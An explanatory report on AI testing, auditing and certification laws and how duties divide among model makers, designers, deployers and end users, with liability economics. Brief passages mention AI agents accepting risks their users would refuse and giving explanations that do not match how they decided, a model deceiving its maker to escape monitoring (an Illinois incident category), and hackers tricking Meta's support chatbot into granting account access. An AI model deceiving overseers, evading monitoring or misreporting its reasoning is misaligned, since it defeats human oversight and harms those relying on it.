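# Mandatory testing, auditing and certification of AI systems, and how responsibility is divided between designers, deployers and end users

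## The parties in the chain and the laws that bind them

Laws on mandatory testing, auditing and certification require someone to check an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company behind it, against a set of rules. Until about 2023, these checks were mostly voluntary, except for products that governments already regulated, such as medical devices. Since then, the European Union, China, South Korea and several US states have adopted binding laws, and New York City has begun to enforce one. An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches the people it affects, so lawmakers also have to decide what each company or person must do.

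### A hiring tool and its five parties

The chain behind a tool that ranks job applicants might begin with a company that trains a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to analyse and produce text. The company licenses the model to other businesses for almost any purpose. A software firm uses the model to build a product that reads and ranks applications, and sells it under its own brand. An employer buys the product, and one of its recruiters interviews the people near the top of the list and rejects an applicant near the bottom.

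The company at the start of this chain is the model maker. The software firm is the designer because it builds the AI system, or has it built, and supplies it under its own name. A model maker is also a kind of designer, but its model has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the end user, who operates the system at the last step. The applicant is an affected person, who never uses the system and may not know it exists.

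EU law calls a designer a "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the EU's main AI law, contains definitions of provider and deployer that closely match the roles above. These definitions depend on what a party does, so one company can hold both roles. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters, for example, is both provider and deployer in the EU. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), by contrast, a company that builds a tool for internal purposes and never offers it to anyone else is only a deployer.

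Under the EU act, the recruiter is not a deployer, because an employee acts under the employer's authority. A self-employed headhunter with her own subscription to the tool would be a deployer. If the applicant used a chatbot at home to polish a cover letter, the applicant is an end user of a different AI system but has no deployer's duties, because the act exempts personal, non-professional use.

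The meanings of "deployer" and "user" change from one law to the next. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In those laws, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party. The model maker therefore deploys the model when it licenses it to the software firm, and the employer does not count as deploying it. The wording is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the Californian act, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

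The term "user" is even more ambiguous. The law firm Orrick explains "deployers" as "users" in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which makes the employer the user. In much technical writing, the user is whoever types at the keyboard, here the recruiter. South Korea's law distinguishes businesses that develop and provide AI from businesses that offer products or services containing it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these roles do not match the EU's provider and deployer, and that either EU party could fall into either Korean category.

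### Models and systems

A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how inputs become outputs. A system is the finished tool that somebody can use. In the hiring tool, the system includes the model, the software firm's instructions to the model, the scoring scale, the data from the application form and the screen that shows the recruiter the list.

Faults can enter through the model or through the system built on it. If the model rates applicants with foreign names lower, every product built on it may have the same problem. If the software firm instructed the model to mark people down for gaps in employment, the fault is only in this system, and nobody who tested the model alone would find it.

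Statutory wording blurs the distinction between models and systems. California defines an AI "model" almost as the EU defines an AI "system": both are machine-based, vary in autonomy, and infer from their input how to generate outputs. The laws are easier to tell apart by the kind of harm they address. The three state frontier laws centre their duties on "catastrophic risk", which means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A hiring tool's biased ranking falls far below that threshold, however many people it shuts out of work, so these laws bind the model maker but do not regulate the hiring tool.

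Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and similar matters, and the statute lists ranking as a form of influence. The law clearly covers the software firm and the employer, but it may not cover the model maker. A company that supplies a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for such a tool, and it does not count if someone built the component in without its actual knowledge. A model maker whose general-purpose licence never mentions hiring is therefore probably not covered. The EU act, by contrast, imposes one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for systems.

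### Rules before harm and after it

Some rules, such as requirements to keep records, run tests or get official permission before sale, apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Liability applies when someone who has suffered a loss claims compensation from whoever is responsible. A regulator can penalise the software firm for not writing the instructions that the law demands, even if every ranking was fair. The applicant may have a claim if the ranking was discriminatory, even though the firm met every requirement.

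Efforts to prevent harm can continue after a system is released. EU providers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems after the sale.

Most of the new US laws set rules that apply before harm occurs and leave compensation to existing law. The New York, Illinois and Colorado acts give injured people no new right to sue. Colorado's act does determine how fault is divided between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

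Four words for before-harm checks often get mixed up:

- A test is a measurement of how a model or system behaves, for instance by feeding the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.
- An audit is an examination, by someone other than those who did the work, of whether claims are true and requirements are met.
- A certificate is an assessor's written statement that a system or an organisation met a stated standard at a stated time.
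- A licence is an authority's permission, without which selling or using the thing is unlawful.

Official names do not always follow these meanings. New York City's "bias audit" of hiring tools is in substance a test, in which an outsider calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The Illinois audit is an audit in the ordinary sense. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework, and does not have to measure the model's behaviour.

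### The main regimes

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either stand-alone systems for a listed sensitive purpose, such as filtering job applications, or AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Both kinds need a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the assessment is done by the designer or by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state.

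| Regime | Whom it binds | Check required | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Designers and deployers | Conformity assessment, by the designer itself except for some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | Designers and deployers | Conformity assessment, within the product's own approval procedure | 2 August 2028 |
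| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model makers | Maker's own evaluation, for models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
| Illinois frontier law | Makers of frontier models | Yearly independent audit, if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| New York frontier law | Makers of frontier models | Maker's own risk assessment, if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
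| California frontier law | Makers of frontier models | Maker's own risk assessment, if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado decision-tool law | Designers and deployers | No test or audit; documents, notices and human review | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City hiring-tool law | Employers and employment agencies | Independent bias audit within the year before use | Enforced from 5 July 2023 |
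| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment and filing, for services able to sway public opinion | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or build it into products or services | Operator's own risk management and records | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred |

The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed that date by sixteen months and the date for regulated products by a year. According to the preamble, this was because the technical standards that designers were supposed to follow were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for assessing conformity.

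Other parts of the act took effect earlier. The first bans on particular uses have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent have applied since 2 December 2026.

The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, as long as the software firm doesn't significantly change its design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their designers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

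In the United States, the binding rules in the table come from states and one city. The federal government so far has a voluntary review of new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) count Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit.

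New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment set the start date at 1 January 2027. Colorado's 2026 act replaced a 2024 law on high-risk systems before that law's main duties had applied. Its start date is less certain than New York's because a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, pending in May, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

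The rejected applicant's protection therefore depends heavily on the place and date. In December 2026, a New York City employer needs a recent bias audit before it uses the tool. A Colorado employer will have to give the applicant an explanation from January, but nobody has to test the tool first. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply for another year. China's measures cover services offered to the public, so a tool that only recruiters see probably falls outside them.

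How strict a regime is depends on how much it covers, whether its requirements are binding, whether an outsider checks compliance, whether anyone can stop a release, and how heavily it penalizes a breach. A regime can be strict in some of these ways and not in others. The EU act has broad coverage, but most designers of stand-alone systems will assess themselves. Illinois requires an outside check but covers only a handful of very large companies. California and New York require those companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins call "a self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate.

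The power to block a release is rarer. A high-risk system may not lawfully go on the EU market without its conformity assessment, and authorities can have it withdrawn or recalled. Illinois and New York forbid large companies to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official has to assess the model before release.

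Penalties vary just as widely. Illinois and New York cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California caps them at $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For all but smaller companies, the EU caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea's ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

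## Why one party and not another should carry a duty

A law that requires checks on a hiring tool has to say who must carry them out. Lawmakers could choose the party that understands and controls the danger, the party that can prevent it most cheaply, or the party that makes money from the tool, and these may be three different companies.

### Knowledge and control

The argument from knowledge and control holds that people should answer for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and could have done something about it. The duty to prevent a harm should therefore fall on a party that meets both conditions. If the software firm instructed the model to mark applicants down for gaps in employment, the firm knew about the instruction and could have deleted it.

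Often, though, no single party has both the knowledge and the control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how these are divided along the supply chain. Model makers know their models' limits and typical failures, but not how customers will use them. The firms that build products on those models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that uses the product understands its own purposes best, but may never hear of a weakness the model maker found. If we applied the principle strictly, all of them might have an excuse.

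A duty that depends on what a party actually knew also discourages companies from looking for problems, because close monitoring can produce evidence against them and a company that barely monitors its system can plead ignorance. The obvious fix is to hold each party responsible for what it could reasonably have found out, which makes testing part of the duty.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, described a related difficulty that he called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone whose contribution justifies blame for the whole. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams write in pieces and often build on other people's code. A biased ranking of job applicants could arise this way, through choices that might each look reasonable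 alone. Perhaps the model slightly undervalues foreign names, the software firm's scoring scale exaggerates small differences, and the employer interviews only the top ten.

Thompson argued for holding officials personally responsible for their own contributions, even where others contributed too. Responsibility needn't shrink as more people share it. Nissenbaum proposed explicit standards of care for software, and strict liability for sellers of faulty consumer programs, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Strict liability lets the law make somebody pay without first settling who was morally at fault, but a company may then pay for an error it had no way of finding.

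In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so on his view nobody is responsible for some of what it does. This gap would arise even if one person had built and operated the whole system.

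People who release an unpredictable machine can be held responsible for it because they usually know it is unpredictable and choose to release it anyway. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view of the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system, which marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for doing so. I think this reasoning identifies a responsible party, but it doesn't settle which precautions that party should have taken.

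### Agents that choose their own methods

When a tool only ranks applicants, the recruiter in theory still makes the decision, but a busy recruiter may follow the ranking without checking it. An employer might instead give an AI agent the goal of filling a vacancy and let it contact candidates, reject applicants and enlist other AI systems to help.

The employer would still set the goal, but the agent would choose the means. Reed and colleagues call these "goal autonomy" and "solution autonomy". They argue that regulation assumes humans can foresee the risks of an activity and control how it is done. With an agent, the employer remains legally responsible, but the agent controls how the work is done.

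Employers answer for what their staff do, but Reed and colleagues think the comparison fails for AI agents because they are less predictable than employees. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept risks that its user would refuse, and its explanation of a decision may not match how it reached the decision. The employer may also be unaware of risks from further up the supply chain, because a supplier might keep them confidential or not have noticed them, and some risks appear only when several components interact.

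Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses an AI agent as the main responsible party, but give suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. British financial regulation already places duties on suppliers in two ways. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to obtain certain promises from the companies they outsource work to, including access for auditors and disclosure of serious problems. The Treasury can also designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, which brings that supplier under direct supervision. Reed and colleagues also suggest that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a human's in the same situation.

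Suppliers will probably resist promising good behaviour from agents they can't predict, and foreign governments may object to British supervision of their companies. The paper is a legal analysis, so it doesn't measure how often agents escape their users' control. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposals would increase the duties of companies like Microsoft.

### The cheapest prevention

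Economists who study accident law usually try to minimise the sum of expected harm and spending on prevention, rather than assign blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "least-cost avoider" in this tradition. If either of two parties could prevent an accident, it would be wasteful for both to do so. The law should therefore place the loss on the party that can prevent the accident more cheaply, which gives that party a reason to do so.

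Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this reasoning assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. That is unrealistic for many AI systems. A software firm can correct its scoring method and an employer can check the results for its own applicants, but each may miss faults that the other would catch.

Suppose that a faulty system would do 1,000,000 of harm. The designer's care costs 24,000 and the deployer's costs 10,000.

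| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10% | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Designer only | 4% | 40,000 | 24,000 | 64,000 |
| Deployer only | 5% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Both | 1% | 10,000 | 34,000 | 44,000 |

The total cost is lowest, at 44,000, when both parties act. If only one could act, it should be the deployer, for a total of 60,000.

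Suppose the law makes each party bear half of any loss. If the designer does nothing, the deployer's care reduces its expected share from 50,000 to 25,000. If the designer takes care, the deployer's care reduces that share from 20,000 to 5,000. Both savings exceed the 10,000 that care costs the deployer, so the deployer takes care whatever the designer does.

The designer can predict this. With the deployer already taking care, the designer could reduce its share of the expected loss from 25,000 to 5,000 by taking care too. That would save the designer 20,000 but cost it 24,000, so it does nothing and the total is 60,000. The designer's care would have reduced the expected harm by 40,000, but half of that benefit would have gone to the deployer.

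If the designer is under a binding duty, it spends the 24,000, the deployer still finds it worthwhile to spend 10,000, and the total falls to 44,000. The designer ends up 4,000 worse off (29,000 instead of 25,000) and the deployer 20,000 better off (15,000 instead of 35,000). We should therefore expect designers to oppose such a duty even when it saves money overall. A duty on the deployer alone would change nothing, since the deployer would spend the 10,000 anyway.

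There are other ways to reach 44,000. The deployer could pay the designer somewhere between 4,000 and 20,000 to take care, if it could verify that the designer did. Or the law could place between 60% and two-thirds of the loss on the designer, which would give both parties enough reason to act, but a legislator would need very accurate figures to find that range. A binding duty also depends on good figures, because requiring the designer to take care would raise the total if that care really cost more than 40,000.

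*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) finds that both parties may take too little care even where care by one would be enough to prevent an accident. The parties may not know each other's costs, so neither can tell which of them a court will later decide could have prevented the accident at lower cost. Care by either one also protects the other from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other. Fines for breaking a safety rule avoid this problem because a careless party pays whether or not an accident happens. However, the paper assumes an ideal regulator and leaves out the possibility that industry captures it.

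### Whoever profits

Another view is that those who profit from a risky activity should be responsible for the harm it causes. Otherwise they would keep the profits while people who gained nothing bore the losses. For example, a job applicant rejected through an AI hiring tool earns nothing from the tool's sale and poses no comparable risk to the company that sells it.

*The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds a similar pattern in the law of compensation for accidents. It argues that people who seek a purely private benefit are liable for harm from any risk that their victims don't impose on them in return, even if the benefit is worth more than the victims' safety.

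Profit is a poor guide to who can find a fault. The model maker, the software firm and the employer all profit from a hiring tool, and the one that earns most may know least about how recruiters use it. A dangerous model is also no less dangerous when a volunteer gives it away for free.

Profit matters more when we consider how much of an activity people do. Shavell shows that people who pay only when they are careless will take proper care but do too much of the activity. In the example, each system still causes 10,000 of expected harm when both parties are careful. A designer that never pays for this harm will ignore it when deciding how many systems to sell. Strict liability would correct that. But the deployer also decides how often to use the system, and for both decisions to come out right, each party would have to bear the full cost of the remaining harm. Dividing that cost between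 them can't achieve this.

So the argument from profit seems to me better at showing who should pay compensation than who should run the tests.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Courts can sometimes make both parties careful without the legislature setting a rule in advance. They could use a negligence rule, under which a party pays for harm only if it took too little care. Suppose a careless designer must pay for the whole loss, and the deployer bears it if the designer was careful. The designer would rather spend 24,000 on care than face an expected loss of 50,000. The deployer would then spend 10,000 to reduce its own expected loss from 40,000 to 10,000. Both take care, as long as the court can work out the right level of care and the parties expect it to do so.

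Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that help determine whether liability or regulation works better, one of which is who knows more about the risk. Companies usually know their own products best, which favours letting them choose their precautions and making them pay for harm. A regulator may know more if it collects incident reports from a whole industry, or if the danger requires research that no single company would fund.

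The second consideration is whether the responsible party could pay. A company with assets of 100,000 can't lose more than that, so it has too little reason to prevent a harm of 1,000,000. The third is whether anyone would sue. In the example with equal shares, if fewer than 40% of harms led to payment, even the deployer would no longer benefit from taking care, so neither party would act and the total would return to 100,000. This is a serious concern with hiring tools, because rejected applicants may not know that software ranked them.

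Administrative cost, the fourth consideration, tends to favour liability over regulation. A court examines a company's conduct only after somebody has suffered harm, but a regulator must also inspect companies that never harm anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats lower enforcement cost as a basic advantage of negligence.

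Very large and very small harms both support the case for some regulation of AI. A catastrophe could cost more than a model maker owns, and a biased ranking may do many small harms that nobody takes to court. The strongest argument for light regulation is that a regulator may not know which precautions work for a technology that changes every few months. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and people who cause harm can escape liability.

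Regulation can also help the companies it binds. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting legal risk discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk if compliance gives firms some protection in court.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

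Even when a rule binds a party that can prevent harm, it may lead another party to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this with a mathematical model of three players: a regulator, a company that makes an AI model (the model maker) and a company that adapts it for a particular use (the designer). The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the model maker builds the AI model to some level of safety, which the designer can raise but not lower. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

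In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and revenue rises in proportion to it. Suppose that the model maker brings safety to a level *a*, the designer raises it to *b*, and they share the revenue equally. With the numbers that Laufer and colleagues use for their worked case, the profits are:

- model maker: *b*/2 − *a*²
- designer: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

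Now the regulator requires the designer, and only the designer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeded. The model maker now knows that the designer must make up any shortfall. If the model maker spends nothing on safety, the designer can still reach 0.49 alone and make a profit of about 0.005. The model maker then earns 0.245 instead of 0.19, so it stops investing in safety. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49 and eliminated nearly all of the designer's profit.

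Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule aimed only at the designer will backfire unless one company takes all the revenue. A rule is weak if it requires less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. A rule that requires at least that much can't backfire in this way.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the designer must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and with equal shares each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rules, the companies couldn't rely on a promise to invest this much, because the designer would gain by investing less once the model maker had finished. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found both effects again.

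It is uncertain how far this applies to real laws. The model treats safety as a single number that the regulator can measure and enforce perfectly, and it assumes customers pay more for safer products. It also lets the designer replace any safety work the model maker skips, which may be impossible if the fault lies deep in the AI model. The proof uses costs that rise with the square of the investment, although Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to steeper curves. The theorem doesn't directly apply to Colorado's law, which sets no minimum level of safety, but the law somewhat resembles the dangerous case because it probably leaves out the model maker.

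### Who held each role in recorded incidents

Records of past harm might show where duties would do the most good, if they reliably identified the parties involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. It studied the 1,901 that involved companies with suitable filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to warn investors of important risks.

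They applied the EU act's definitions of provider and deployer to the use that led to the harm, and recorded private individuals as "personal use". A separate category, "upstream provider", covered whoever supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. One company could hold several roles.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the roles from the incident records and news articles, and a smaller model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, so deployers were evidently harder to identify.

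Who held each role varied between incidents. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google was the provider and there was no deployer, since the student was using it privately. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers, Amazon was the deployer and the records didn't identify the robot's maker. Meta was both provider and deployer when hackers tricked its support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. One database had listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, which is why Allmendinger and colleagues didn't rely on the databases' labels.

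The study's figures by role measure how often companies had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk, not how often each role was involved in harm. Companies had done so before 58% of incidents in which they were only the provider, 38% in which they were both provider and deployer, and 24% in which they were only the deployer. This fits the idea that designers know more about a system's dangers, but there are other explanations. Deployers may cover AI failures with general warnings about faulty products. Tesla probably also raises the figure for providers, since it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents and private drivers don't count as deployers.

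Model makers rarely appear as suppliers of components, and counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. Few harms may begin in the underlying model, or journalists may seldom trace them back to it. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. In the full collection, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use have no organisation on record as the system's provider or deployer.

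## What designers and deployers must do

The EU's AI Act treats the hiring tool as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of sensitive purposes. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on how well they might do a job almost certainly profiles them. The software firm therefore has all of a designer's duties. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text gives these duties as amended.

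### The designer's duties in the EU

Article 9 requires the software firm to manage risk throughout the tool's life. The firm has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Even if the instructions tell recruiters to read every application and treat the ranking as advice, the firm should expect some to read only the top ten.

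The firm should first try to design a risk out of the tool. If it can't, it should add controls where appropriate and tell the deployer what it needs to know about the risk. The article requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no figure. The duty doesn't cover risks that neither better design nor better information could reasonably reduce.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will rank, and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where the tool will be used, since a tool trained on American applications may misjudge French qualifications. The firm must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which can be difficult if it doesn't know which applicants belong to which group. The act therefore lets designers process sensitive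 data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, but only with safeguards and when other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough.

Before selling the tool, the firm must write technical documentation showing how the tool meets the requirements, and keep that documentation for ten years. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The tool must automatically record events while it runs, so that someone can later trace what happened. The firm must keep any of these logs it controls for at least six months.

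The instructions for use must state the tool's intended purpose, how accurate it was in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a mediocre tool might comply if its designer discloses its limits.

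The tool's design must also allow a person to oversee it. A recruiter should be able to understand its limits, interpret a score, disregard the ranking and stop the tool. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The firm can build safeguards against this into the tool or specify measures for the employer to take. For example, the tool might hide the ranking until the recruiter has written her own assessment.

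Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. They must also state what managers and other staff are responsible for. A small firm can have a simpler system, as long as it still ensures compliance. Whatever its size, the firm must then pass a conformity assessment, put the CE marking on the tool and register it in an EU database.

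Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after the sale. If the firm has reason to think the tool breaches the act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. Article 73 normally gives the firm at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, with shorter limits for deaths and some other severe cases. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a biased ranking might have to be reported even if nobody was physically injured.

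Many of these duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". This wording lets the same articles cover both a hiring tool and a lift. But until the delayed technical standards provide the details, a small firm can't be sure how much work is enough.

### Importers, distributors and employers

If the software firm is outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU to keep its documents available and deal with the authorities. A representative who has reason to think the firm is breaking its duties must resign and tell the authorities why.

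An importer must check that the designer has carried out the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative. It must also check that the tool has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions. A distributor, which resells a tool already on the EU market, mainly checks the marking and the accompanying papers. Neither has to test the tool. Both must hold it back if they have good reason to think it doesn't comply, and a distributor that has already sold it must correct or recall it, or make sure someone else does.

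The employer's duties, which are in Article 26, mostly concern how it uses the tool. It must:

- follow the instructions
- give the job of overseeing the tool to people with enough competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- monitor how the tool works
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them

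An employer that also ranks its existing staff for promotion must inform those workers and their representatives before it starts.

If the employer has reason to think the tool may endanger people's rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, the employer must suspend its use and inform the designer or distributor, as well as the authorities. After a serious incident, the employer must immediately tell the designer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

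These duties are much lighter than the designer's. The employer doesn't have to examine the training data or prove that the tool is accurate. That makes sense if the designer can do this once for all its customers. The employer is better placed to check whether a recruiter has time to read applications, or whether a form is collecting the wrong information. But an employer with two recruiters and no technical staff may struggle to recognise a risk that would require it to stop using the tool.

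Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the listed purposes. It also covers deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

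The council's assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the tool
- which groups the tool could affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The council can draw on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the designer, and must send the results of its assessment to the authorities. It doesn't need their approval, and Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the council must abandon the tool. The assessment may still reveal a problem early, but a council could complete the form without changing anything.

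### Model makers

The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties under Article 53 of the EU act. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk", which roughly means its capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale.

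The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US frontier laws. Under Article 55, the maker of such a model must evaluate it, including by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave. The maker must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risks include serious effects on fundamental rights, so a bias that spread from one model into hundreds of hiring products might count, although Article 55 doesn't require the maker to test for bias in hiring.

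The software firm needs more from the model maker than general documentation. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to meet its own duties. The EU's AI Office may recommend contract terms, but these will be voluntary. A small firm buying from one of the world's largest companies may have to accept whatever terms it is offered.

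The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on publication and incident reports. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large model maker to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company chooses its thresholds and can change them, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

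Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

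The Illinois text recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the maker loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its maker to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

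Only the last of these can trigger a report before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights but hadn't yet hurt anybody, the maker wouldn't have to report the theft under this definition. That seems a serious gap, because officials could do more to limit the damage if they heard about the theft immediately.

Illinois and New York give the maker 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives 15 days. Illinois shortens the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois keeps individual reports out of public records, and its emergency agency will publish only combined, anonymous information about them, starting in 2029.

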